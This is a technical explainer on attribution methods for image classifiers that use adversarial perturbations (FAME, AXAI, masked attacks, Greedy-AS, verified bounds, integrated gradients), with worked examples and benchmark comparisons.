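The same applies to blurring, because positive and negative changes largely cancel. In *An Adversarial Approach for Explaining the Predictions of Deep Neural Networks* (2021), Rahnama and Tseng attacked a ResNet34 on ImageNet images. The average signed change was about −0.0000001, although 15% of the changes were above 0.0018.

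Blurring replaces each score with a weighted average of the scores around it, which joins nearby scores into connected regions but makes their locations less precise. *FAME* uses a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 7.7 pixels. This spreads a single pixel's score into a spot about 18 pixels wide at half its height, with a peak about 1/370 of the original score. A lone pixel with a score of 1 then peaks at about 0.003, while the middle of a broad patch where every pixel scores 0.01 stays at about 0.01. The blurred map therefore ranks regions by how densely the attack changed them, and can lose a single pixel that was decisive.

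Zhang and Günther compared blurs with standard deviations from 0.8 to 13 on a photograph of a face with sunglasses. The narrowest blur left a noisy map, already strongest around the nose and mouth, and the widest highlighted almost the whole face. They thought a moderate blur gave the best balance, but chose 7.7 to make their maps comparable with class activation maps. They suggested narrower blurs for tasks that need fine detail. Elliott and colleagues instead reduced the scatter during the attack by adding a penalty on the perturbation.

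Dividing every score by the largest one removes the perturbation's absolute size from the map, so a prediction that changes under a tiny perturbation can have the same map as one that needs a perturbation 20 times larger. Even a meaningless perturbation produces a map with a highest score of 1. *CAPE* (2024) raises a similar objection to normalized class activation maps, whose values show relative importance within a map but not how much a region contributed to the output. An analyst should therefore report the perturbation's L2 norm and the fall in the margin next to the map.

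### *FAME* and its parent attack

*FAME* uses an attack called LOTS (layerwise origin-target synthesis). Rozsa, Günther and Boult designed it to fool face recognition systems (*LOTS about Attacking Deep Features*, 2016). Many of these systems compare two faces by their deep features, the list of numbers a late layer of the network computes for each photograph. LOTS alters a photograph of one person until its features are close to those of another person's photograph. The loss is half the squared Euclidean distance between the two lists.

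As in *FAME*, each step divides the gradient by its largest absolute entry, so the most sensitive value moves by 1/255. LOTS then clips the pixel values to the valid range.

Dividing every entry by the same positive number preserves the ranking. Dividing the four-pixel gradient (4, −2, 2, 1) by 4 gives (1, −0.5, 0.5, 0.25), which has the same direction as the L2 step, whereas a sign step gives (1, −1, 1, 1).

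Over many steps, LOTS corresponds less closely to the L2 attack. When one gradient entry is much larger than the rest, all the other pixels move less in that LOTS step, so the image moves a much shorter distance than it would if the gradient were spread evenly.

For image classification, *FAME* lowers the class logit instead of the feature distance and always takes 500 steps. Rozsa and colleagues used 500 steps only as an upper limit and stopped their attack as soon as the altered face fooled the system. They found that longer runs produced highly visible changes, which they no longer considered adversarial.

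These settings do not tightly bound the norm of the perturbation. A value that moves by 1/255 in the same direction at each of 500 steps could move by 500/255 in total, almost twice the range from black to white, so only clipping limits it. On a 224 by 224 colour image, the L2 length of one step ranges from 0.004, if one entry dominates the gradient, to 1.5, if all the entries are equal. If the L2 norm of the gradient were 30 times its largest entry, 500 steps in a straight line would give a perturbation norm of 59 before clipping. The norm has to be measured afterwards, and it will differ from image to image.

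A run this long can also erase the ranking that the step preserves. Suppose all four pixels in the example start at 0.5 and the attack lowers the margin with LOTS steps. The prediction changes at step 41, when the pixel changes are still in the ratio 4:2:2:1. A reaches its limit after 128 steps, and B and C reach theirs by step 255. After 500 steps, A, B and C have all changed by 0.50 and D by 0.49, so the map is almost uniform. In a real network, most gradient entries are far smaller than the largest, so fewer values reach a limit, but those that do are the ones that should have scored highest.

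This effect is a reason to stop early or use smaller steps. Zhang and Günther tried step sizes from 1/255 to 16/255 in runs of 100 steps. The main regions on the map stayed the same, but the largest steps added some noise to the background.

### How *FAME* scored on ImageNet

Zhang and Günther tested *FAME* on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, five from each of 1,000 classes. They used only images that all their networks classified correctly, so the results provide little evidence about mistaken predictions. They measured how much the maps overlapped with hand-drawn boxes and ran a deletion test called ROAD-Delete.

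ROAD (Remove and Debias) addresses a flaw in older deletion tests, which replace every removed pixel with the same fixed value. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) showed that the shape of the removed area can reveal the class. If the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right, for example, a hole on the left reveals the answer. They trained a network only on the shapes of the areas that attribution maps had selected in CIFAR10 images. For one attribution method, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images.

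ROAD fills each removed pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, which makes the removal hard to detect. The four adjacent pixels each have a weight of 1/6, and the four diagonal pixels each have a weight of 1/12. If some neighbours are missing too, ROAD solves for all the missing values together. It then adds a little random noise.

Rong and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods twice, once by removing the most important pixels first and once by removing the least important first. With a fixed fill value and without retraining the classifier, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.01. With the new fill, the correlation rose to 0.58.

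In ROAD-Delete, a higher score means the classifier's output deteriorates more when the pixels ranked most important are removed. The table gives the results for a ResNet50. FullGradCAM, one of the methods compared, combines gradient information from the input and all the intermediate feature maps, whereas Grad-CAM uses only the last feature map.

| Measure | *FAME* | Grad-CAM | FullGradCAM |
|---|---|---|---|
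| ROAD-Delete, 10% of pixels removed | 0.425 | 0.267 | 0.253 |
| ROAD-Delete, 30% removed | 1.150 | 1.035 | 1.020 |
| ROAD-Delete, 50% removed | 2.167 | 2.256 | 2.289 |
| Box overlap (IoU), threshold 0.3 | 46.1% | 38.8% | 48.8% |
| Box overlap (IoU), threshold 0.5 | 29.1% | 23.4% | 33.1% |
| Box overlap (IoU), threshold 0.7 | 10.8% | 10.2% | 13.1% |

*FAME* was clearly the best at finding a small set of pixels that the prediction depends on. Its lead shrank at 30%, and at 50% it fell behind both other methods. One likely reason is that its top scores mark the most sensitive spots, while the other methods' broad maps cover the rest of the object better.

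The deletion results cover only half of the usual pair of tests. Zhang and Günther left out the insertion version of ROAD on ImageNet because recognizing an object requires larger connected regions, and pixel-level methods tend to mark separate spots. That reason is sensible, but *FAME* would probably have done worse on the omitted test.

The overlap figures depend partly on how the perturbation is processed. A threshold of 0.3 keeps every pixel that scores at least 30% of the maximum. In the four-pixel example, it keeps A, B and C if the map uses absolute values but only A if it uses squares. A wider blur also usually enlarges the area above the threshold. *FAME* and FullGradCAM differ by only 2.7 percentage points at this threshold, so a different blur might change the gap.

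### Feature-map cells that respond to distant pixels

Zhang and Günther also used *FAME* to trace single cells of a network's last feature map back to the image. The attack pushes the activations in one cell towards zero, and the map shows which pixels it changed to do so. Each cell in the 7 by 7 grid lies over a block of 32 by 32 pixels. Grad-CAM enlarges its map on the assumption that each cell describes the block beneath it.

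In a ResNet101 given an image of a bear, some cells depended on a small part of the animal, such as the head or an ear, while others depended on large areas of the body and the background. In face recognition networks, the cells of the shallowest network depended on areas close to their own positions, but in two deeper networks the cells along the top edge depended on the centre of the face.

A cell in a class activation map can be influenced by a part of the image, its receptive field, that may be much larger than the block the cell covers on the enlarged map. The map could therefore highlight the forehead when the high score comes from the nose. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes a worst case in which the map misses the pixel responsible for the prediction.

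The evidence from *FAME* consists of pictures, and its settings may overstate the distances. Each cell's map is scaled to its own maximum of 1, which hides how strongly the cell responds, and 500 steps may bring in distant pixels that had little influence in the original image. In *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) found that the influence of pixels on a unit follows a bell-shaped curve and that only a fraction of the theoretical receptive field has real influence.

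*Extending Class Activation Mapping Using Gaussian Receptive Field* (2020) builds on that result by spreading each cell's score over the image as a bell-shaped spot instead of interpolating between neighbouring cells. This corrects for cells that respond to a wider area than their own block, but it would not correct for those in the deep face networks, whose area of influence had moved away from their position.

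A more controlled experiment avoids the weaknesses of the *FAME* pictures. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) trained a network that could not use the lower part of the image. Most class activation methods still gave positive scores to that part. An enlarged class activation map is therefore weak evidence of exactly where the important pixels are, even if it overlaps well with the object.

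### Face recognition

For pairs of faces, *FAME* alters one photograph to make its deep features less similar to those of the other. The resulting map marks the regions that make the two faces' features similar. Zhang and Günther tested this on photographs with sunglasses or scarves, surveillance images taken from different distances, and pairs of frontal and profile views.

Two tests measured how matching accuracy changed as pixels were deleted or inserted. With the deepest network tested, on faces with sunglasses, *FAME* had the best scores on both: 56.1 for deletion, where lower is better, against 58.1 for the next best method, and 92.1 for insertion against 91.2. It also led in most of the other comparisons, usually by a small amount, but several competitors had better deletion scores on the most distant surveillance images.

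### Counting strongly attacked pixels

Rahnama and Tseng's earlier method, AXAI, scores segments of the image instead of single pixels. It runs an L2 PGD attack, usually with 20 steps, and records the signed change to every value. It then marks the 15% of values with the most negative changes and the 15% with the most positive. A separate algorithm, QuickShift, divides the image into segments of nearby pixels with similar colours. A segment's score is the share of its values that are marked. The explanation consists of the K highest-scoring segments, where the user chooses K.

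The method always marks 30% of all values, even if none of them matters much, so the average score, weighted by segment size, is always 0.3. Counting marked values makes the map insensitive to a few extreme changes, but a value just past the threshold counts as much as the largest change in the image.

Rahnama and Tseng derived the 15% threshold from a second attack. They took images on which the first attack had fooled the classifier, went back to the originals and attacked only the values that had increased or decreased the most. They gradually included more values until the prediction changed. On average, this took about 15% of the values from each end, both for an AlexNet on CIFAR10 and for a ResNet34 on ImageNet.

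Attacking only the marked 30% of the values lowered the ResNet34's accuracy to 7%, while attacking only the other 70% left it at 88%. This is roughly what the linear approximation predicts. If the changes follow a normal distribution, the outer 30% of the values account for about 78% of the squared norm and of the first-order effect on the margin. On CIFAR10, accuracy went from 78% to 26%, back up to 50% and then down to 7% as the attack covered more of the middle of the distribution, although it should have fallen steadily.

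The case for using one threshold everywhere is weaker. Rahnama and Tseng found no statistically significant differences between the average changes in different images and concluded that attacks behave consistently. But these averages are close to zero because positive and negative changes cancel, so their similarity is little evidence of where the large changes are.

Rahnama and Tseng got the same explanation of one ImageNet photograph from a single L2 step as from longer PGD runs, and saw small differences only when they used 50 times as many segments. The perturbation was nearly the same after the first step as after later ones, which suggests that their attack mostly reproduced the gradient. The much longer runs in *FAME* move farther from the original image, which may explain why its maps kept changing after the first step.

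AXAI was also applied to a VGG16 classifier on CIFAR100, a detector of buildings in overhead images, a spoken-word recognizer and a film-review classifier. In one ImageNet example, the attack changed "convertible" to "sports car", and the highest-ranked segments covered the doors. Blurring the doors produced the same change of class, so by this simple test the segments were necessary for the original prediction in this case.

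On the ImageNet test set, blurring each image's five highest-scoring segments lowered the ResNet34's accuracy to 43%. Blurring the next five instead caused a smaller drop of 22%. The ranking therefore carries some information, but without a comparison that blurs random segments of similar size, it is unclear how much of either drop comes from blurring alone.

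## Measuring how much a chosen region matters

An analyst often chooses a region before running an attack, such as the sheep in a photograph or the grass behind it. A masked attack tests that region without the blurring that Rahnama and Tseng used. It searches for the smallest change to the region's pixels that overturns the prediction, leaving all other pixels unchanged. The size of that change gives a single number for the region instead of a map.

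### Running a masked attack

A masked attack is PGD with one extra operation: at every step, the analyst sets the perturbation to zero outside the region. Hsieh and colleagues define the quantity that this attack estimates as

r(S) = the smallest ‖δ‖ for which x + δ gets a different class and δ is zero outside S,

where S is the set of pixels that may change. The analyst estimates r(S) by binary search over budgets, as for a whole image. Starting from a range of 0 to 4, ten halvings narrow the answer to an interval of 0.004.

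It is best to mask the gradient before normalizing it. If the analyst normalizes the whole gradient to length 1 and then masks it, a region that holds 1% of the gradient's squared norm gets steps of length 0.1 instead of 1. The attack may then run out of steps before it has used its budget, which would make the region look less important than it is.

Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, similarly found that some standard step sizes left much of the budget unused when they attacked random subsets of pixel values. For L2 attacks with T steps and a budget of ε, they used a step length of 2ε/√T, which is 0.6 for a budget of 3 and 100 steps. They derived it by treating the steps as a random walk, an assumption they considered almost certainly false but useful.

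Cropping an ordinary perturbation to the region is not a substitute for a masked attack. On the four-pixel image, with a margin of 1 and a gradient of (4, −2, 2, 1), the unrestricted L2 attack darkens pixel A by 0.16. That change alone lowers the margin by only 0.64, so the prediction stays the same. Enlarging the change to 0.25 reduces the margin to zero in this linear example. In a real network, however, the attack computed its change to A while also changing the other pixels, and a different change to A might work better on its own.

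### The norm inside a region and the norm outside it

Hsieh and colleagues measure every region twice. The inside norm is r(S), found by attacking only the region. The outside norm is the same quantity for the rest of the image, found by freezing the region and attacking everything else. (Their names for the two are Robustness-S_r and Robustness-S̄_r, with a bar over the S for the complement.)

They treat a low inside norm as a sign that the region is necessary and a high outside norm as a sign that it is sufficient, assuming that small perturbations can substitute for removing pixels. They call the resulting regions only "loosely necessary and sufficient".

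For a linear classifier, both norms follow from the gradient. If g_S is the part of the gradient that lies in the region, then

r(S) = M / ‖g_S‖₂.

Godfrey and colleagues prove a general version for other norms and for perturbations confined to any subspace. On the four-pixel image it gives these values:

| Pixels that may change | L2 norm of their gradient | Minimum perturbation norm r | 1/r² |
|---|---|---|---|
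| A | 4 | 0.25 | 16 |
| B, C and D | 3 | 0.33 | 9 |
| All four | 5 | 0.20 | 25 |

The inverse squares of the norms add up (16 + 9 = 25), unlike the norms themselves, because the squared L2 norm of a gradient is a sum over pixels. Dividing by 25 gives A a share of 64% and the other three pixels 36%, which are also their shares of the fall in the margin under an unrestricted L2 attack. This makes the inverse square a more convenient regional score than the norm. Under L-infinity, the inverse norms add up without squaring (4 + 5 = 9).

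In a linear model, the outside norm adds no information because the inside norm and the whole-image norm determine it. In a real network, the inverse squares of the inside and outside norms may add up to more or less than the inverse square of the whole-image norm, and the difference shows how the two regions interact.

In the photograph with two sheep, either sheep is enough for the label. If a perturbation of norm 0.2 is needed to hide each sheep from the classifier, an attack confined to one sheep never succeeds, so each region has an infinite norm and an inverse square of 0. An attack on both succeeds at a norm of √(0.2² + 0.2²) = 0.28, which has an inverse square of 12.5. The inverse squares of the two regions add up to less than this total because the classifier can still use one sheep when the other is hidden.

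Now suppose the classifier needs both the head and the body of a single sheep to make its prediction, and a perturbation of norm 0.2 on either part overturns it. An attack on the whole animal also needs a norm of 0.2, since changing one part is enough. The inverse squares of these norms are 25 for the head, 25 for the body and 25 for the whole animal, so the values for the two parts add up to twice the value for the whole.

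The two-sheep case shows why testing regions only one at a time can mislead. *FAME: Formal Abstract Minimal Explanation for Neural Networks* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026), a different method from Zhang and Günther's *FAME*, makes the same point about proofs. Two pixels may each be irrelevant alone but decisive together, so proving that changing each one is harmless does not show that changing both at once is harmless.

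### Why larger regions need smaller perturbations

A large region can have a low inside norm just because it contains many pixels. If every gradient entry has size h, a region of n values has an L2 gradient norm of h√n, so r = M/(h√n). A region four times as large therefore needs half the L2 norm. Under L-infinity, r = M/(hn), so the larger region needs only a quarter of the norm.

The inside norm can hide differences between regions of different sizes. Suppose a sheep covers 20% of a photograph and grass covers the other 80%. If the gradient entries on the sheep are twice as large as those on the grass, the squared entries add up to the same total in both regions (0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1), so the two inside norms are equal. An analyst who compared only the norms would conclude that the grass matters as much as the sheep.

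Godfrey and colleagues found that trained networks follow these scaling rules closely. They ran PGD on 10,000 ImageNet photographs with a ResNet50, allowing only a random subset of pixel values to change, and plotted the success rate against the budget. Smaller subsets needed larger budgets. When they multiplied the L2 budget by the square root of the subset's share of all values, or the L-infinity budget by the share itself, the curves for different subset sizes nearly coincided. Smaller networks for handwritten digits and CIFAR10 behaved the same way.

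The success rate fell markedly only when fewer than about 10% of the values could change. Almost any region of moderate size can therefore support a successful attack, even one unrelated to the object. A successful attack alone is very little evidence that a region matters, and the perturbation's norm is informative only when compared with the norms for similar regions.

One quick way to correct for a region's size is to use the scaling rule. Perturbing a random 10% of the pixel values should require about √10 = 3.2 times the norm needed for the whole image. If a sheep's head covers 10% of the image but needs only 1.5 times the whole-image norm, the inverse square of its norm is 44% of the whole image's, more than four times its share of the area. This correction is limited because the experiments used scattered values, whereas a head is a connected patch. Large gradient entries tend to cluster,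 so the norms needed for connected patches probably vary more from place to place.

A better comparison is to move the same mask to other positions in the image and repeat the attack with the same settings. This keeps the region's size, shape and connectedness constant. If the attack requires a smaller norm on the head than at 95 of 99 other placements, area is unlikely to explain the low norm. The comparison works poorly for a region that covers half the image, because every other placement overlaps it heavily.

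Dividing the image into equal squares also removes differences in area. In *Interpreting Attributions and Interactions of Adversarial Attacks*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2021) used an 8 by 8 grid and ran targeted masked attacks on many combinations of squares. Each square's score was its Shapley value, the average change in the required norm when the square is added to a set of squares the attack can already change. This handles the two-sheep case because some of the sets already include the other sheep. They also added a narrow border around the image that the attack could always change, because otherwise the norm for an empty set of squares would be infinite.

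The regional scores were computed with both an L2 attack and an L-infinity attack. For one portrait, the L-infinity perturbation covered the whole picture almost evenly, but the regional scores from that attack were concentrated on the face. Across three networks and four datasets, the overlap between the L2 and L-infinity scores was 0.68 to 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the overlap between the sizes of the perturbations was 0.47 to 0.67. These are averages over only ten images, but they suggest that the choice of norm affects regional scores less than it affects a map of the perturbation.

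Hsieh and colleagues account for region size by plotting the norms at several sizes. They rank the pixels by an attribution map, let the top 5% change, then the top 10%, and so on up to 45%, and plot the inside norm at each size. They plot the outside norm as a second curve. Two maps can then be compared at equal region sizes, and the area under each curve gives a summary score. Masked attacks can therefore be used to test maps produced by other methods.

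Such curves need a rule for regions where no attack succeeds. For example, if pixel A in the four-pixel image is almost black, clipping may leave no valid change to A alone that changes the prediction. The norm for that region is then infinite, and a few infinite norms would dominate any average. Setting a maximum norm and reporting how many regions reached it solves this.

### The bias from replacement colours

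The usual alternative to a masked attack is to replace the region with a fixed colour and record how the output changes. Hsieh and colleagues object that this favours pixels far from the replacement colour. Replacing a black pixel with black leaves the image unchanged, so the pixel gets a score of zero regardless of how much the classifier relies on it. An explanation chosen to do well under black replacement can therefore leave out a black dog.

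They prove this for several attribution methods, including integrated gradients and a single-baseline version of Shapley values. For integrated gradients the proof takes one line, because the score is a multiple of the difference between the pixel and its baseline. The same argument applies to the deletion and insertion tests, since removing or restoring a pixel that already has the replacement colour changes nothing. Blurring has a similar weakness, because parts of the image that are already smooth look the same afterward.

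The proofs cover only pixels that already match the replacement exactly. In a linear model, replacing any other pixel i lowers the margin by g_i times its old value minus its new value. If A has a value of 0.1 and C a value of 0.9 in the four-pixel image, black replacement lowers the margin by 0.4 for A and 1.8 for C, so C appears more important although its gradient is half as large. White replacement raises the margin by 3.6 for A and 0.2 for C, so A appears more important.

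The effect was large on handwritten digits, where most pixels are black. Hsieh and colleagues computed SHAP scores with a black baseline and then ran deletion tests with different replacement values. With black replacement, SHAP scored 66, the best of all the methods (lower is better). With white replacement it scored 648, worse than the 496 for a random ranking of the pixels. Greedy-AS, their own attack-based method, scored 252 with black replacement and 224 with white.

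On ImageNet, integrated gradients had the best insertion score, 215, when the test's replacement value was 0, the same as the method's baseline. When the replacement value was 1, its score fell to 136 and Greedy-AS had the best score, 190. A benchmark can therefore favour a method simply because the two share a baseline.

Zero is still the right score for a black pixel when its contribution is measured relative to a black image. The score is misleading only when someone takes it to mean that the classifier does not use the pixel. Masked attacks are also biased towards pixels that have room to change and places where evidence for another class is easy to add.

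### Searching for the region

So far the analyst has chosen the region. Hsieh and colleagues also search for the best set of pixels of a given size, the one with the lowest inside norm or the highest outside norm. Trying every set is impossible because there are about 10¹⁶⁹ ways to choose even 20% of the 784 pixels in an image of a handwritten digit.

Their simpler search, Greedy, starts with an empty set of pixels. At each step, it runs a masked attack with each remaining pixel added to the set in turn, then keeps the pixel that improves the norm most. Its drawback is that it evaluates pixels one at a time. Turning a 7 into a 9 takes a whole stroke of white pixels, and no single pixel in that stroke has much effect alone.

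Greedy-AS (for "aggregation score") judges each pixel in the company of others. One round works as follows:

1. Draw 5,000 random subsets of the pixels not yet chosen.
2. Add each subset to the pixels already chosen, and estimate the inside or outside norm with masked attacks.
3. Fit a linear regression that predicts the norm from which pixels each subset contained.
4. Use the regression coefficients as scores, and add the best-scoring 5% of pixels to the chosen set.

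If the regression used all possible subsets, each coefficient in the first round would equal the pixel's Banzhaf value, a game-theory quantity similar to the Shapley value. The Banzhaf value is the average effect of adding the pixel to a set of other pixels when every set is equally likely. With only 5,000 subsets, the coefficient is an estimate of that value. A 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels, about ten times the number of subsets, so the regression cannot determine a separate coefficient for every pixel. Grouping pixels into patches reduces the number of coefficients to a manageable level.

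The regression was essential. On ImageNet, the area under the inside-norm curve, where lower is better, was 58.45 for Greedy and 43.97 for Greedy-AS, which adds the regression. A random ranking scored 56.11, slightly better than Greedy. A single round of regression scored 47.07. Repeating the regression helped more on the outside norm, where higher is better. One round scored 24.54 and the full Greedy-AS method scored 31.62.

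### Results on ImageNet

Hsieh and colleagues compared Greedy-AS with seven other methods and a random ranking on 100 ImageNet examples, using a ResNet and L2 attacks. The table gives the areas under the curves. In the deletion and insertion tests, they replaced removed pixels with random values.

| Method | Inside norm (lower is better) | Outside norm (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
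|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy-AS | 43.97 | 31.62 | 219.52 | 183.66 |
| Gradient | 45.53 | 27.13 | 276.78 | 86.16 |
| Counterfactual | 46.10 | 27.12 | 281.12 | 97.33 |
| Integrated gradients | 46.28 | 26.01 | 256.51 | 109.94 |
| Expected gradients | 48.82 | 26.88 | 244.88 | 150.81 |
| Random ranking | 56.11 | 17.98 | 314.82 | 31.73 |
| Leave-one-out | 58.46 | 22.29 | 290.10 | 63.90 |
| SHAP | 60.02 | 18.25 | 143.27 | 28.06 |
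| Optimized masks | 158.01 | 21.56 | 615.13 | 135.98 |

Expected gradients averages integrated gradients over many baselines. Leave-one-out replaces one feature at a time. The counterfactual method searches for a small change to a limited number of pixels that alters the prediction.

Greedy-AS had the best inside and outside norms, as expected, since its search optimizes them. Its lead on the inside norm was small and, in t-tests, not statistically significant against the plain gradient or the counterfactual method. The insertion result is better evidence for Greedy-AS because the method does not optimize that score directly.

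The plain gradient did very well for such a simple method. Hsieh and colleagues suggest that it benefits from having no baseline. Another reason is that r(S) = M/‖g_S‖₂ in a linear model, so choosing the pixels with the largest gradients gives the lowest possible inside norm and the highest possible outside norm. A more elaborate method can beat the gradient on these two measures only where the network is nonlinear.

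SHAP clearly won the deletion test, with 143.27 against 219.52 for Greedy-AS. Hsieh and colleagues suspect that SHAP found adversarial artefacts, which are pixels that are easy to exploit but meaningless to people. They point out that SHAP's ImageNet maps look noisy and that earlier work found that the deletion test favours such artefacts.

This explanation fits poorly with their table. If SHAP had found pixels that were especially vulnerable to small adversarial changes, its inside norm should have been low, but it was worse than that of a random ranking. Scattered noise alone cannot explain the result either, since a random ranking also scatters its pixels and scored 314.82 on deletion. The pixels SHAP found seem to matter when they are replaced outright but not when they change slightly. This is plausible because SHAP itself works by replacing pixels, and it weakens the assumption that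 small perturbations can stand in for removal.

Greedy-AS maps also proved unstable. On handwritten digits, Hsieh and colleagues searched for image changes of norm 0.1 or less that would most alter which pixels ranked in the top 20%. Up to 61% of the selected pixels changed for Greedy-AS, compared with 45% for the gradient and 20% for expected gradients. They attribute this to the sensitivity of the classifier itself, which an attack-based method is meant to reflect. The maps did pass a basic test of whether they depend on the network's weights. When the researchers reset the last layer to random weights, the correlation between the old and new maps was only 0.18, compared with 0.30 for the gradient.

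Later tests by another group were less favourable. In *Don't Lie to Me! Robust and Efficient Explainability with Verified Perturbation Analysis*, Fel, Ducoffe and colleagues (2022) ran Greedy-AS on a different ImageNet network, VGG16, with 1,000 subsets per round instead of 5,000. It again had the best inside norm, but its insertion score of 0.047 was the lowest of the 11 methods compared. The earlier good insertion result may therefore depend on the network or the number of subsets.

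### Upper bounds from attacks, lower bounds from verification

Every norm in these results is an upper bound on the norm of the smallest perturbation that would succeed. If an attack succeeds with a perturbation of norm 0.30, the true minimum might be 0.29 or 0.05.

Verification gives a lower bound on the minimum norm, which is the largest budget within which a verifier can prove that no perturbation changes the prediction. If the verifier succeeds at 0.12, the minimum norm lies between 0.12 and the upper bound of 0.30.

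The simplest verifiers propagate intervals through the network. Each pixel can take any value in a small range, and from these ranges the verifier computes a range for every unit in the first layer, then the second, and so on up to the logits. The ranges cover every permitted perturbation, including those no attack would find. If the predicted class's lowest possible logit is above the highest possible logit of every other class, no permitted perturbation can change the prediction.

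These ranges are often too wide. Suppose the sheep logit is 2 + d and the cow logit is 1 + d, where d depends on the perturbation and lies between −1 and 1. The margin is always 1, but the sheep logit can fall to 1 and the cow logit can rise to 2, so comparing their separate ranges can't rule out a cow prediction. A verifier that directly bounds the difference between the logits avoids this mistake because d cancels.

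Fel and colleagues built an attribution method, EVA, on such bounds. EVA starts from the adversarial overlap, the largest amount by which any perturbation within the budget can raise a rival class's logit above the predicted class's. This equals the lowest reachable margin with its sign reversed. The verifier computes an upper bound on the overlap, and a bound of zero or less proves that the prediction is safe within that budget.

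EVA scores a region by computing this bound with all pixels free to change and again with the region frozen, then taking the difference. In the four-pixel example with an L2 budget of 0.1, the exact overlap is −0.5 when all pixels can change, because the margin falls from 1 to 0.5. It is −0.7 when A is frozen, so A scores 0.2. Freezing B, C and D together gives −0.6, so they score 0.1. EVA is closely related to the outside norm, but it fixes the budget and measures how much freezing the region reduces the perturbation's effect.

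Each of the two upper bounds is guaranteed to hold for every permitted perturbation, but this doesn't guarantee that the score is accurate. The score is the difference between the bounds, and each may be too high by a different amount. If the verifier returned 0.3 and 0.2 instead of −0.5 and −0.7, both bounds would be valid, but A's score would be 0.1 instead of 0.2. Boumazouza and colleagues likewise criticize hybrid methods such as EVA for often losing the mathematical properties of a formal explanation.

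On handwritten digits, the best verifier that Fel and colleagues tested gave an average bound of 1.55. This is well above zero, so the verifier did not prove the prediction safe for a typical image. EVA still had the best deletion and insertion scores on this dataset. On the inside norm, it came second with 0.069, behind Greedy-AS at 0.061 and just ahead of the plain gradient at 0.071.

Fel and colleagues argue that Greedy-AS had an advantage in that comparison because both the method and the test used PGD. A region where PGD works well would score better than an equally sensitive region where it gets stuck. They also report that tighter bounds generally gave better maps. The insertion score rose from 0.588 with simple intervals, whose average bound was 4.58, to 0.736 with the tightest combination. However, another verifier did slightly worse than simple intervals on all four of their tests,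 despite its tighter average bound of 2.66.

The method could not keep its guarantee for ImageNet. The version for large networks runs random perturbations through most of VGG16, records the lowest and highest activations near the end, and applies verified bounds only to the remaining layers. Random samples will miss some extremes, so the result no longer covers every perturbation.

*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) defines sufficiency formally. It calls a set of pixels a robust explanation if holding them fixed provably keeps the prediction unchanged under any perturbation of the other pixels within the budget. This means the outside norm is proved to exceed the budget. The whole image always qualifies, so the aim is to find a small set.

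Their largest network had about 230,000 ReLUs and had been trained to make verification easier. On three handwritten digits, with an L-infinity budget of 0.25, the average explanation contained 457 of the 784 pixels. For 207 of these, the verifier found a perturbation that changed the prediction when the pixel could vary along with others. For the other 250, it ran out of time. Verifiers continue to improve, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest comparison of their speed and scale. But for ordinary ImageNet classifiers, an analyst will usually have only the upper bound from an attack.

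### When the attack fails

A failed masked attack shows only that one search, with its particular steps, loss and starting point, found no successful perturbation within the budget. The region may be insensitive, but the steps may also have been too short, the gradient may have been close to zero at the start, or the most useful pixels may already have been black or white. Only a verifier can rule out a successful perturbation, and if it runs out of time, the result is inconclusive.

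A weak attack overestimates both norms. Attacking inside the region therefore makes it look less necessary than it is, and attacking outside makes it look more sufficient than it is. Claims of sufficiency need the stronger attack because they depend on the attack failing.

Comparisons between regions have the same uncertainty. If attacks find norms of 0.5 for the sheep and 0.8 for the grass, the true minimum for the grass could still be 0.4. Proving that the sheep has the smaller minimum requires a verified lower bound above 0.5 for the grass. Without one, the analyst can at least use identical settings for both regions, add steps and random restarts, and check whether the order stays the same.

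Nested regions can be used to test the attack. A larger region cannot require a larger norm than a smaller region inside it, because any perturbation of the smaller region is also allowed in the larger one. If the attack finds 0.5 for the sheep's head but 0.6 for the whole sheep, the second search missed the smallest perturbation. Restarting it from the perturbation of the head guarantees a result of 0.5 or less. De Palma and colleagues use a similar shortcut in their search. When they allow another pixel to change, they start from the result of the previous attack and vary only the new pixel.

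## Adding up gradients along the path of the attack

A perturbation map scores each pixel by how much the attack changed its value, but the analyst usually wants to know how much that change lowered the output. After a long attack on a real network, squaring the changes gives only a rough estimate of that effect.

Some methods use the gradients that the attack computes at each step. They multiply each small change in a pixel's value by the gradient at that point and add up the products. The sum is the pixel's score, which estimates how much of the change in output came from that pixel. If the attack brightens a pixel and later darkens it again, both changes count toward its score.

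### Integrated gradients

This accounting comes from integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues developed without using attacks. For an output F, an image x and a baseline x′, the score of value i is

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα.

The integral is the average of the i-th gradient entry along the straight line from the baseline (α = 0) to the image (α = 1), and the factor in front is the change in value i along that line.

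The scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. On a short stretch of the line, the output changes by roughly the sum of each value's gradient times the change in that value. Adding up all the stretches gives the total change, and the error approaches zero as the stretches get shorter. Software approximates the integral with a sum over a finite number of points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the true change, and they recommend checking the sum and adding points if it is off.

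If the output at the baseline is close to zero, as it usually is for a black image, the scores add up to roughly the whole output. However, with a black baseline, black pixels always score zero. Wang and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a black dog and a white dog, which a classifier labelled "Labrador retriever". With a black baseline, integrated gradients gave positive scores to the white dog and a mixture of positive and negative scores to the black one. When the researchers removed the black dog, the prediction changed to "English foxhound". When they removed the white dog instead, the prediction stayed the same, although the white dog may still have contributed to the score.

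### Why completeness does not settle the scores

Integrated gradients belongs to a family of path methods, which can take any route from the baseline to the image. The scores add up to the same total whichever route is used, but the route can affect how that total is divided among the pixels.

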